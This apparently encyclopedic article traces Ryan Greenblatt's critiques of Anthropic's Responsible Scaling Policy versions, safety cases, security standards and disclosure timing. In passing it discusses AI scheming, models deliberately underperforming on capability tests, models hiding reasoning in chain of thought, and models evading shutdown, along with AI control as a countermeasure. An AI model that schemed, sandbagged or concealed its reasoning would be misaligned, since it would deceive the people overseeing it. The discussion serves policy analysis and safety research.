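# Ryan Greenblatt's criticism of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and other AI companies' safety policies

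## The first Responsible Scaling Policy and Greenblatt's qualified support in 2023

A Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is an AI company's statement of which safeguards its models need as they become more capable, and what it will do if those safeguards are not ready. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and other leading AI companies followed with their own. These policies began as voluntary commitments, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its own as a voluntary framework.

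Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a technical AI safety organisation. He has commented on AI companies' safety policies since 2023, mostly on Anthropic's and mostly in forum posts and comments. He began as a qualified supporter who thought Anthropic's first policy was worth having but left out the most important part.

### The policy and its versions

The idea of an RSP came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined an RSP as specifying the level of capability that a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR called RSPs a first step and expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough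 to contain the risk.

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a numbered series of safeguards modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. A capability threshold, the point at which a model's dangerous abilities call for stronger safeguards, separates each level from the next. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. By catastrophe Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused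 by an AI model.

Each level had rules for training and storing a model and further rules for using it. At ASL-3, the storage rules mainly concerned the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copied them would have the model. Before release, outside experts also had to test the model and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. These are if-then commitments, meaning that if a model has a given capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place or wait until it does. Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that includes improvements in technique) and also every three months. It set the tests to trigger somewhat below the capability level that worried it. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training while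 it worked out whether the test had been too cautious.

The policy set no such rules for ASL-4. Anthropic guessed that the level might involve, among other things, models that could replicate in the real world and evade shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop them. But it thought it was too early to define the level with any confidence. It promised to define ASL-4 capabilities, and the tests that would give early warning of them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It would likewise define ASL-5 before it first trained an ASL-4 model.

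Anthropic could also revise the policy with the approval of its board of directors, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described as an external panel of experts with no financial stake in the company. It promised to publish each change before acting on it. It also said it could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

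It has used that right often. Anthropic lists nine versions up to July 2026:

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | "ASL" now means a set of safeguards, no longer a class of models; an argued case takes the place of fixed tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New capability thresholds; end of the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
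| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Wider exemption for insiders in the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the earlier unilateral commitment to pause |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026 | Changes to thresholds, risk reports and their outside review |

### The dialogue with Habryka

In the autumn of 2023 Greenblatt discussed the new policy with Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong. They published the exchange there as *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023).

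Habryka liked one part of the idea, which was that a policy could work as a contract between AI companies and the public. A company would name a capability threshold and commit to pausing if a model reached it. He did not think Anthropic had written such a contract. He thought its policy had no real "teeth" and felt that people kept defending it by pointing to the ideal RSP that ARC Evals had in mind. He also disliked the name, because it implied that responsible scaling is possible and that an AI company should keep scaling by default. Greenblatt agreed that the name was misleading but thought the harm was small.

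Habryka's deeper objection was that Anthropic wanted one document both to describe accurately what it expected to decide in various circumstances and to bind it to decide in a certain way. If going back on the document would have serious consequences, the leadership has a reason to leave out anything it might regret. Readers then get neither a firm commitment on the hard questions nor an honest picture of how the leadership weighs them. Habryka thought this was why the rules for ASL-4 were missing. He would have preferred frank interviews in which someone asked Anthropic's founders why they were building a technology they thought might kill everyone. He also proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments", in which companies would state when they would stop and when they would resume, so that others could criticise those conditions.

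Greenblatt thought this name better described what RSPs were already meant to be, though it left out countermeasures, which matter because the right moment to stop depends on which protections a company already has. The double purpose did not trouble him much either. He saw it as mostly a benefit that a published policy could make it harder for a company to become less safe. A policy could also mark some sections as firm and others as a best guess, as Anthropic had roughly done with ASL-4. The text of version 1.0 does not settle who was right. It is detailed about the nearest levels and much less so about later ones. Habryka's account would predict this, but so would Anthropic's own explanation that nobody had yet built an ASL-4 system.

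Greenblatt supported the policy because other people could use it to challenge the company. He suggested rewording METR's definition so that an RSP sets out what a developer *claims* it can handle safely. Once the claim is in writing, outsiders can argue that it is not good enough, and employees can cite it when they object internally or blow the whistle. He thought that even a policy he considered wildly unsafe would be progress at other companies, because it would give people something concrete to argue about.

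He also said he agreed with most of Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). Christiano argued that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's reduce risk, because they create urgency around protective measures and make a pause more likely if those measures come too slowly. He added that they are no substitute for regulation. But Greenblatt put the underlying risk higher, doubted that RSPs could reduce it to 1%, and thought a fivefold reduction more realistic than a tenfold one.

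They also disagreed about how much any test could show. Habryka worried that a company with billions of dollars at stake would work towards whichever benchmark it had to pass in order to continue. Greenblatt agreed about tests meant to show that a dangerous model is safe to use, but he was more confident in tests of whether a model has reached ASL-3 or ASL-4 at all. He thought reasonably good ones were possible even if a deceptive model tried to underperform on them, though he conceded that he had not thought much about whether they would still work against a determined effort to make a capable model look weak. For ASL-4, Anthropic had promised the sort of test that he considered feasible.

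### The IOU and the 60% forecast

Greenblatt called the policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions", meaning those about ASL-4, and added that this was "probably ok-ish". Anthropic had written firm rules for ASL-3 but had only promised to write them for ASL-4. Greenblatt said he was not very worried about ASL-3, which dealt mainly with misuse, whereas an ASL-4 model might escape human control.

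Greenblatt then estimated how likely Anthropic was to follow through. He gave a "maybe 60%" chance that, if no model triggered ASL-3 within two years, Anthropic would produce ASL-4 evaluations and some ASL-4 safeguards that sounded specific to him in that time. This was a slightly higher bar than Anthropic's most detailed wording, which covered capabilities and tests but did not mention safeguards. The estimate was also generous, since Greenblatt later said he had been trying to argue the optimistic case.

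Habryka roughly accepted the number, but the other 40% bothered him. In those cases, the policy would have reduced the pressure on Anthropic and won over many leaders in AI safety without the important part ever appearing. He believed that most people working on AI safety already had jobs at AI companies, and that within a few years too many careers would depend on good relations with those companies for anyone to withdraw support, so he thought objections had to come early to have any effect.

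Greenblatt advised withholding full endorsement until the ASL-4 standards and evaluations existed, and keeping up some pressure in the meantime. He wanted people at AI companies to write down in advance the conditions under which they would publicly quit, so that they would not get used to each small step. Habryka answered that he could certainly withhold his endorsement, but that the endorsements that counted would increasingly come from people who had not withheld theirs. Greenblatt did not really have a reply. He expected Habryka to lose influence over time and said he was not sure what Habryka should do about it.

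Greenblatt thought somebody would hold Anthropic to account, and named the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the people at ARC Evals, and various Anthropic employees who seemed to him sincerely interested in a good policy. Anthropic's board approves changes to the RSP and only has to consult the Trust, though Greenblatt thought the Trust approved them, which he was not certain about. Habryka had already complained that a large enough majority of shareholders could overrule the Trust, and that Anthropic had not said how large. Greenblatt thought OpenAI and Google DeepMind were much more likely than Anthropic to make promises they never kept.

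### What happened to the promise

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, after tests suggested that it might help novices make biological weapons. The company called the step "precautionary and provisional" because it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 but could not clearly rule this out. It said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4.

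The journalist Garrison Lovely then compared the release with the 2023 policy in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). He reported that Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but that the policy then in force contained no public definition. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that changes go through the board in consultation with the Trust. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that Anthropic had originally promised the warning-sign tests as well.

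Anthropic's records support him on this point. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect less than two months before the release, and the changelog records a decision "not to maintain" the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, so it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The same version added a threshold for models that could make a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists nearly as capable as a world-class state bioweapons team. So Anthropic did part of what it had promised, and its reason for dropping the rest is fair as far as levels are concerned. But that reason does not explain why it could not define tests for each threshold in advance. On that question, Anthropic had argued in October 2024 that its best tests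 change too often to fix them beforehand.

Anthropic did this "quietly" on its website, where the summary of version 2.1 mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the old one. The changelog inside the policy document is explicit about the change. This supports Greenblatt's argument for written policies fairly well, since Lovely could complain only because Anthropic had published both texts. But Anthropic did not restore the promise after he complained. And although the Trust should have had a chance to object before the change took effect, a freelance journalist raised the matter in public, which is closer to what Habryka had feared.

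Greenblatt's 60% forecast cannot be scored as he stated it, because its condition failed. The two years would have run until the autumn of 2025, and ASL-3 came into force that May. Arguing that nothing had triggered ASL-3, because Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 was over the threshold, would be a strained reading, given that Anthropic had designed the original tests to trigger on early warning signs. Even that reading would not help the forecast much, because version 2.1 contains deployment and security standards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 but not for ASL-4, version 2.2 changed only a footnote, and the next version did not appear until February 2026.

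Greenblatt had first put the question more simply, without a separate probability, asking whether Anthropic would flesh out ASL-4 evaluations and safeguards before a model triggered ASL-3. It mostly did not. The company must have had some way of assessing Opus 4 against ASL-4, since it ruled the level out, but it had not committed to particular tests beforehand, which is what fulfilling the IOU would have required. It has since given up the approach altogether. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls specific lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid" and instead describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about its risks.

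## How specific safety requirements should be, and when they should fall due

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced several detailed ASL-3 rules with a general requirement to show that its safeguards were good enough. Greenblatt defended the change, although he had criticised the first policy for leaving its most important rules unwritten.

### The new ASL-3 standard

Version 1.0 listed security measures for ASL-3. Anthropic would track every software component it used, store sensitive weights centrally, search its premises for signs of intrusion and set traps to detect attackers. Anthropic also promised a fuller list once RAND, an American research institute, had published a report on protecting model weights. RAND did so in May 2024, but the fuller list never appeared.

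Version 2.0 still mentioned many such measures, but mostly as examples of what Anthropic expected to do. Anthropic now had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered attackers such as criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. The rules for deploying a model similarly moved closer to requiring a safety case, which is a structured, checkable argument that a system's risk is acceptably low in its intended use.

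Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) gave the new version a mixed review. Stein-Perlman, who compared AI companies' safety practices, accepted the looser deployment rules because it is hard to work out the right safeguards in advance. But he found the security standard too vague, more like a discussion of "security themes" than an if-then commitment. He said it would fail the "LeCun test", which a policy passes if it would still work at a company whose leaders, like the AI researcher Yann LeCun, doubt that AI poses catastrophic risks. With fewer fixed rules, a lot depends on who judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and Stein-Perlman thought the judges were little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

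A critic from the non-profit SaferAI made a similar complaint about the capability thresholds. In version 1.0, one threshold was a 50% success rate on a set of autonomy tasks. In version 2.0, it was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or to dramatically speed up AI progress. The critic had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology matured.

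The old threshold, however, was less precise than it looked. Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of treating the 50% score as a warning sign when the policy made it the threshold itself. An Anthropic employee disagreed, and another commenter reread the policy and concluded that the 50% applied to a broad class of tasks, from which Anthropic had picked five for its test. Five tasks are too few to show whether a model has reached the threshold, since a model that can do exactly half of all such tasks has an even chance of passing two or fewer out of five. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation.

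Greenblatt replied to the complaint about security in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. He agreed that Anthropic had dropped various specific measures, but he thought the new standard was much more specific on the points that mattered most, which were what the company had to defend against and how it had to check its defences. Version 1.0 had referred broadly to "non-state attackers", while version 2.0 specified which groups were in and out of scope. He still thought the new standard would fail the LeCun test, because the guidance on auditing was not precise enough, and he hoped later versions would improve on it.

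A company can carry out every security measure on a list and still have its model weights stolen. An employee might copy them for a competitor even if the company keeps a perfect inventory of its software. If the standard instead requires protection against corporate spies and employees, such a theft shows that the company failed to meet it, and a tester can look for weaknesses beforehand by acting as one of these attackers.

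Stein-Perlman then added a note saying he had changed his mind and agreed with Greenblatt. He wished firm commitments to particular safeguards were the best approach, but nobody yet knew which safeguards would matter most, so committing a company to some of them would waste resources. He now thought more general commitments were better, although strong versions of them would need external auditing.

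Version 2.0 provided for little of that. Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security, including independent testing, and to share the findings with its management. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic said in the thread that he knew of no outside body that could currently do the stronger kind of audit Stein-Perlman wanted. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, replied that her organisation did have limited capacity, but that companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. Greenblatt was probably right that the new standard was easier to test against, but in 2024 Anthropic did most of the testing itself.

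### Whether companies could show that the risk is very low

Requiring a company to show that its safeguards are sufficient protects people only if the company stops when it cannot do so. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt argued that companies would probably fail to show this for the most dangerous systems and would carry on anyway.

Greenblatt used "high-assurance safety case" to mean a thorough argument, which others could audit, that a company's AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggested that the total risk over the company's lifetime might have to be below 0.25%. He guessed that at this level a developer under no outside pressure could acceptably go ahead without delaying to reduce the risk further. He based this figure partly on ordinary death rates, since about 0.2% of people under 50 in developed countries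 die each year, but he had some sympathy for a limit of 1%. Ideally, he wrote, the whole industry would share a single limit of roughly 0.25%, because otherwise the total risk would grow with the number of companies.

No company had clearly committed to this. Anthropic's October 2024 policy described the original version as a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but Greenblatt could not find such a commitment in the rules of either. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards.

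Greenblatt's forecast concerned AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all remote cognitive work. He estimated that if companies built such a system within four years, they would have less than a 20% chance of making high-assurance safety cases for it. These safety cases would also have to cover earlier models that were dangerous enough to matter, so a company could not take large risks with one model to make the next one safe.

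Greenblatt thought security alone might rule it out. A company would very likely need the highest security level in RAND's report, which means protecting its weights against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. He thought no company was likely to manage this within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.

The company would also have to deal with scheming, where an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Greenblatt started from the view that scheming was reasonably likely, and he thought existing tests could not rule it out. He saw about a 15% chance of an optimistic case in which all the evidence was favourable. Even then, he would put the chance of scheming at around 3%, and the company would need to reduce the risk by a further factor of about twelve or thirteen to reach 0.25%.

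Part of that reduction could come from AI control, measures that prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it is scheming. Greenblatt's organisation works on control, but he saw a 40% chance that companies could not achieve even a tenfold reduction at a cost they could bear. A tenfold reduction would only bring 3% down to 0.3%, which is still slightly too high. He did not expect a breakthrough in understanding how models work internally to make up the shortfall in time.

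Earlier AI systems might speed up the safety work. In an estimate he considered optimistic, Greenblatt assumed one year of AI that triples the pace of research and another year of AI that makes it ten times as fast. After allowing for delays and for work that is hard to speed up, he arrived at about six extra years' worth of research. Five of those years would come from the more capable systems, and the company would first need good evidence that these systems were not sabotaging the research.

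If a company could not make its case, it would have to pause for many years unless everyone else paused too, and Greenblatt thought it would then stop being a leading developer. In most of these situations, he did not want a company that was notably more responsible than its rivals to pause, because by continuing it could use its own AI to reduce the risk from the others. He wrote that he would think less of Anthropic if he believed it would pause under such a rule, and he advised people to reconsider supporting the company if they did so because they expected it to pause.

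Greenblatt was therefore less enthusiastic about research that was useful only for safety cases. He worried that some people were building tests that could support a claim of safety but would not change anyone's decisions if they indicated danger. He preferred work that could produce clear evidence of danger or show which safety techniques worked best. He also wanted people to plan for rushed developers and to estimate the risk even when no limit on it would hold. He thought safety cases for a 5% risk were more achievable than cases for 0.25%, but he expected them to have much the same effect as ordinary risk analysis.

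The best reply to this is probably from a commenter in a separate forum discussion, who argued that companies would have a reason to do much more safety research, and would face less competitive pressure to cut corners, if they had to demonstrate that they were keeping risks at an acceptable level. Other industries already have similar arrangements. Greenblatt's argument does not really contradict this, because he was mostly predicting what companies would do without such a requirement. He thought sufficiently strong government action was unlikely in the time available, and said that someone much more optimistic about regulation might reach a different conclusion about which research was worthwhile.

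Safety cases could also be useful without stopping anyone. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, an overview of the debate, includes the view of Lucas Texeira and colleagues that safety cases help basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers work together. But AI researchers may not be writing them well. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) found that safety cases for advanced AI differ significantly from the established methods for safety-critical systems, and argued that this makes them less effective. Better methods might help, but they would not supply the missing evidence about scheming.

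Greenblatt's four-year forecast runs roughly to the end of 2028, so it is too early to judge whether it was right. Anthropic has since moved in the direction he expected. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company now presents some of its earlier unilateral commitments only as recommendations for the whole industry.

### Deadlines tied to model releases

Companies already test a model before releasing it and publish a document about it, known as a model card or system card, on release. The easy way to introduce a new requirement is to add it to that process. Greenblatt's *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides* (August 2025) was mainly about disclosure rules, though he thought the argument also applied to other safety requirements and to voluntary norms.

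He worried about the quality of the work. Companies are often in a great hurry to release a model, so anything that could hold up the release has to be ready on time, even if the result is poor. Safety researchers then use their time inefficiently because they have to finish quickly.

A release deadline also draws attention to the wrong moment. Greenblatt thought most of the risk probably came from companies using models internally. By the time a company releases a model, its employees have very likely been using it for a while, and someone could already have stolen it. Even people who know this might come to act as though the danger began on release day. If a company never releases a model, the deadline never arrives, which would matter most if its internal models were far ahead of its public ones.

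Greenblatt preferred reports every quarter. Failing that, companies could publish the information within a set period after release, such as a month. He would also require them to report on an unreleased model if it was clearly more capable than their public ones and they had been using it for long enough. To make this less burdensome, companies could wait a few months before disclosing the information. If AI progress became much faster, the reports would have to be more frequent.

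Suppose a company must publish an assessment of whether its newest model could sabotage safety research. Staff start using the model on 15 January, the release is planned for 1 March, and a thorough assessment takes eight weeks. If the assessment is due before release, the researchers have a little over six weeks. They can ask the company to postpone the launch, but Greenblatt would expect them to come under pressure to rush. If the assessment is due in a quarterly report on 31 March, they can finish it by 12 March and have time to check it, but the public will have used the model for a month before seeing the results. Unlike the pre-release deadline, the quarterly one can still apply if the company cancels the release.

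The example also shows the risk of waiting. Staff will have used the model for almost eleven weeks by the end of March, and a serious problem could arise in that time. Greenblatt acknowledged that his approach relied on evidence from earlier models to judge later ones. He thought this was acceptable while progress was fairly slow and continuous, provided that safeguards had some margin. Ideally they would be strong enough for any model the company had a reasonable chance of training in the next six months. He did not want to make everything due before internal use began, because that would make the rush worse and companies would resist it.

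Anthropic's experience suggests that a quarterly schedule can also cause rushed work. Version 1.0 of its policy called for tests every three months. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months because, the company explained, the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. A report could avoid some of this by drawing on work already completed, but a company would have to avoid running a full set of tests each time.

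One commenter on the post suggested auditing the organisation as well as its models. An auditor would check whether a company had suitable policies on when to test and what to disclose, and whether it followed them. The commenter noted that Anthropic had already undergone a similar audit, under an international standard for management systems, though it did not cover the most important risks. This is a good reply because it doesn't depend on finding the perfect date for requirements to fall due. But it raises the same problem as the debate over version 2.0, since a company would have to let an outsider look closely enough to judge.

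## The change to Anthropic's security requirements in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which sets rules for protecting model weights. Greenblatt had defended those rules the year before because they specified which attackers Anthropic had to withstand. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to the standard. The next day, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, Greenblatt (2025) accused Anthropic of quietly weakening the requirements at the last minute.

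### The new footnote

Anthropic made the change in a footnote about insiders. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised to mitigate "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

A "sophisticated" insider is anyone, whatever their skill, who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. A basic insider has neither kind of access. The definitions overlap, since an engineer who has no access now but could request temporary access fits both. Anthropic's change, which it called "a minor revision", kept "internal employees" on the list of attackers that the standard covered, but the footnote to those words now excluded the employees best placed to steal a model.

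### What the exemption might cost

Greenblatt doubted that the revision was minor, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees it exempted. Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" meant. He guessed that the exemption covered anyone who could work with the weights without going through a restricted interface that Anthropic was very confident was secure. That could be a large share of the technical staff.

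A large exemption could also weaken protection against outsiders. The standard still required Anthropic to be highly protected against organised cybercrime. Criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's access, so Greenblatt was somewhat sceptical that Anthropic could meet this requirement without being protected against its own employees. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes controls that partly address this concern. Employees who needed access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access was temporary. Anthropic said this made it less likely that one compromised account would expose the weights. The exempted employees still faced these controls, but Anthropic no longer promised that the controls would be enough to stop them.

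Greenblatt also thought the change would make it harder for staff to judge whether the company was meeting its policy. The simplest check for a security-minded employee is to consider how easily they could steal the model weights themselves. If the standard requires protection against employees like them, and they conclude that they could do it, they have found a failure that colleagues will readily understand. If the standard exempts such employees, they have to argue about how well the company would withstand a criminal gang. In 2023, Greenblatt had supported written policies partly because employees could cite them when raising objections.

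At the time, two capability thresholds required ASL-3 security. The first covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was the entry-level researcher threshold from version 2.0. According to Greenblatt's summary, Anthropic justified the edit by arguing that theft accounted for little of the risk from amateur weapon-makers and that the risk from automated research did not depend on theft.

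On weapons, Greenblatt answered that as models became more valuable, people might steal one for other reasons. It could then spread widely and become more dangerous as users found better ways to draw out its abilities. But he had some sympathy for Anthropic on this point, and later in the thread he said there was a defensible case that the security bar was reasonable for the weapons threshold.

He disagreed more strongly about research. A model that can replace a junior researcher is also fast, cheap, and better than any human at some narrow tasks, so a hostile or less careful developer that obtained it could speed up its own work. Greenblatt guessed that a model just over the threshold would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast. He thought the forecast *AI 2027* would put the figure at about two.

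ASL-3 security also had to suffice until models reached ASL-4, meaning they could substantially help state weapons programmes or dramatically accelerate overall AI progress. Greenblatt thought Anthropic might not require stronger security until its models made AI research about five times as fast, and that it might notice this late if its measurements lagged. On his numbers, the same protections might have to cover everything from a 1.5-fold to a fivefold acceleration.

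A foreign government would have a strong motive to steal a model near the top of that range, yet the standard did not require protection against governments that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic justified this exclusion by saying further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. This is plausible for a model that helps amateurs make weapons, because a state has its own experts, but much less plausible for a model that makes AI research several times faster.

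Greenblatt thought Anthropic should probably require ASL-4 security once a model could replace a junior researcher, although he did not expect even ASL-4 to withstand a determined attack by a state. Anthropic had said it would probably require more than ASL-3 security at the higher research threshold, but it had not committed to this. It had also already dropped its promise to define ASL-4 tests in advance.

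### Whether Anthropic had broken its policy

The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic had been out of compliance before the edit. Under both versions, the company had to upgrade to ASL-3 safeguards once it could no longer show that a model was far enough below a threshold. This requirement applied even though Anthropic called the upgrade for Opus 4 precautionary. If Anthropic reached this point before 14 May, the old standard applied. Greenblatt was concerned that the protections Anthropic had ready met the new standard but not the old one, and he asked why it would otherwise have changed the standard.

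Greenblatt allowed for several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, and it could have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the edit took effect. A late security assessment might have found a weakness, which the company then covered with temporary measures, though he thought compliance should not depend on such a last-minute check. It was also technically possible that Anthropic decided Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after the edit. He hoped this was not the case, because the company would then have made the decision within about a week of release. He thought it would be especially bad if Anthropic had delayed its tests until the requirements were weaker.

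Under version 2.1, if Anthropic could not meet the standard immediately, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that were faster or simpler but gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. They had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If no such measures were adequate, the company had to delete the weights. Anthropic therefore would not have violated the policy if its usual protections fell short of the old standard, provided that temporary measures approved in this way made up the difference.

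Anthropic had also been preparing for some time. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary. A sudden discovery that Opus 4 might be dangerous is therefore a poor explanation for the late edit. But Anthropic's account of the decision does not include the date on which it found that it could not rule out the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the old standard ever applied to Opus 4. Greenblatt had reasonable grounds for suspicion, but he neither showed nor claimed to have shown that Anthropic had broken its policy.

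One commenter questioned whether a late change was wrong, since a company may understand a risk better as the decision approaches and honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. The commenter accepted that outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from biased judgement, but saw that as a reason to prefer something other than voluntary policies, not a reason to treat voluntary policies as though they were already binding.

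Greenblatt replied that much of the point of a published policy is that people can criticise it in time to improve it. He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes have to weaken its policy just when the time came to apply it. But he thought people should by default hold this somewhat against the company, particularly if it gave no satisfactory explanation. Anthropic had not explained the timing. The commenter was fairly sympathetic and suggested that companies allow a period for public comment before a change takes effect. Even two weeks would have given Greenblatt time to raise his questions before Anthropic relied on the new wording.

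### The stakes and the comparison with other companies

Greenblatt did not think that current models posed an existential risk. He guessed that they would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year if companies used no safeguards. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, so it can reflect a small chance of a very large disaster. He thought that somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was not a serious problem if it was temporary, since Anthropic had meant its weapons threshold to be cautious. He was worried that outsiders could see so little of what a company was doing. As a bare minimum, he wanted more outside scrutiny, auditing and public risk assessment before anyone relied on policies like this one to keep the public safe.

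Greenblatt gave Anthropic credit for publicly listing and explaining its policy changes, and said that most of its rivals had worse policies. As far as he could tell, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to cross the ASL-3 threshold and had much worse safeguards. He also doubted that Anthropic could rule out that its smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported that Sonnet 4 showed only modest improvements and did not come close, but Greenblatt thought the evidence was too weak to support such confidence, because models already did substantially better than expert virologists on some of the best available tests.

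One possible defence of Anthropic is that less secure companies will build equally powerful models anyway, or release the weights publicly. Greenblatt answered that Anthropic had meant its policy to describe what would keep risks acceptable if every developer followed it, so weak security at other companies did not show that Anthropic's standard was sufficient.

Greenblatt did not always rank Anthropic first on openness. Later in 2025 he complained that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI did not say whether they trained their models against their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Some forms of this training could teach a model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI said it did not train its models this way, and Greenblatt thought it was doing better than the others but still not disclosing enough. He took Anthropic's silence as some evidence that it did use this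 training, because its reporting was otherwise thorough. Anthropic clarified the matter in its documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Whether the policy was "toothless"

One reader of Greenblatt's note took the edit as support for the view that RSPs are "toothless" publicity. The reader expected the company to revise the policy or the tests if a policy got in the way of a release. Greenblatt mostly agreed that Anthropic's policy was toothless. But he said its employees did not see it as mere publicity, and guessed that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, did not either.

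Greenblatt expected any requirement that involved judgement, such as a safety case about misaligned AI, to depend on what Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, thought was reasonable. Both were much less worried about misalignment than he was. Stein-Perlman had made a similar complaint in 2024 about who judged the safeguards.

If Anthropic could not meet even this subjective standard, Greenblatt expected its leadership to do what it thought best anyway. It could use the flexibility in the rules, edit them in a way it could defend, or loosen them substantially and say that other developers were taking fewer precautions. He did not expect clear, deliberate breaches. He also doubted that ordinary employees could do much to change major decisions by pressuring the leadership, though he thought new evidence might change them. In 2023 he had named sincere employees among the people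 who would hold Anthropic to account.

Greenblatt still saw some uses for the policy. He expected it eventually to include transparency commitments with some force. These would not stop Anthropic from going ahead, but they might make it widely known whether the leadership, or reasonable outsiders, thought the risk was large. The policy might also eventually include serious security requirements. He did not expect Anthropic to meet them in time if AI advanced quickly, but they could still create expectations about what adequate security looks like. Google DeepMind had already set some security expectations for itself, and he thought it was reasonably likely to follow them if doing so was not too burdensome. Anthropic might also use its policy to resist investors who wanted it to spend less on safety.

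Greenblatt wrote that people's feelings about the situation would depend on how much they trusted Anthropic's leaders. He guessed that LessWrong users tended to be too pessimistic about the decisions those leaders would make, and Anthropic's employees too optimistic. One commenter objected that integrity was not really the problem. The commenter thought Anthropic's people were better able than most to discuss the dangers of AI sensibly, but doubted that they could withstand the financial pressures of a trillion-dollar industry while unable to discuss most of their work with outsiders. Greenblatt agreed that these pressures should make people less optimistic. Another commenter had come to trust Google DeepMind slightly more than Anthropic, partly because Google already had the money and computing power it needed. The May edit does not settle the argument, since a company might make the same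 change after an honest reassessment or because it was rushing to release a model.

### The dispute over cloud providers

The wording of the footnote caused another argument later in 2025. On the day Anthropic announced a partnership that would put Claude in Microsoft's data centres, Oliver Habryka argued that the company was probably violating its policy. Amazon and Google already hosted Claude, and model weights are only as secure as the data centres that hold them. The ASL-3 standard covered corporate espionage teams, and Habryka thought this had to include teams at the cloud companies themselves. He did not believe Anthropic could withstand a team that had physical access to the machines and the support of the cloud company's executives.

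Habryka thought this was unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year, and he did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless. His main concern was whether its written commitments meant anything.

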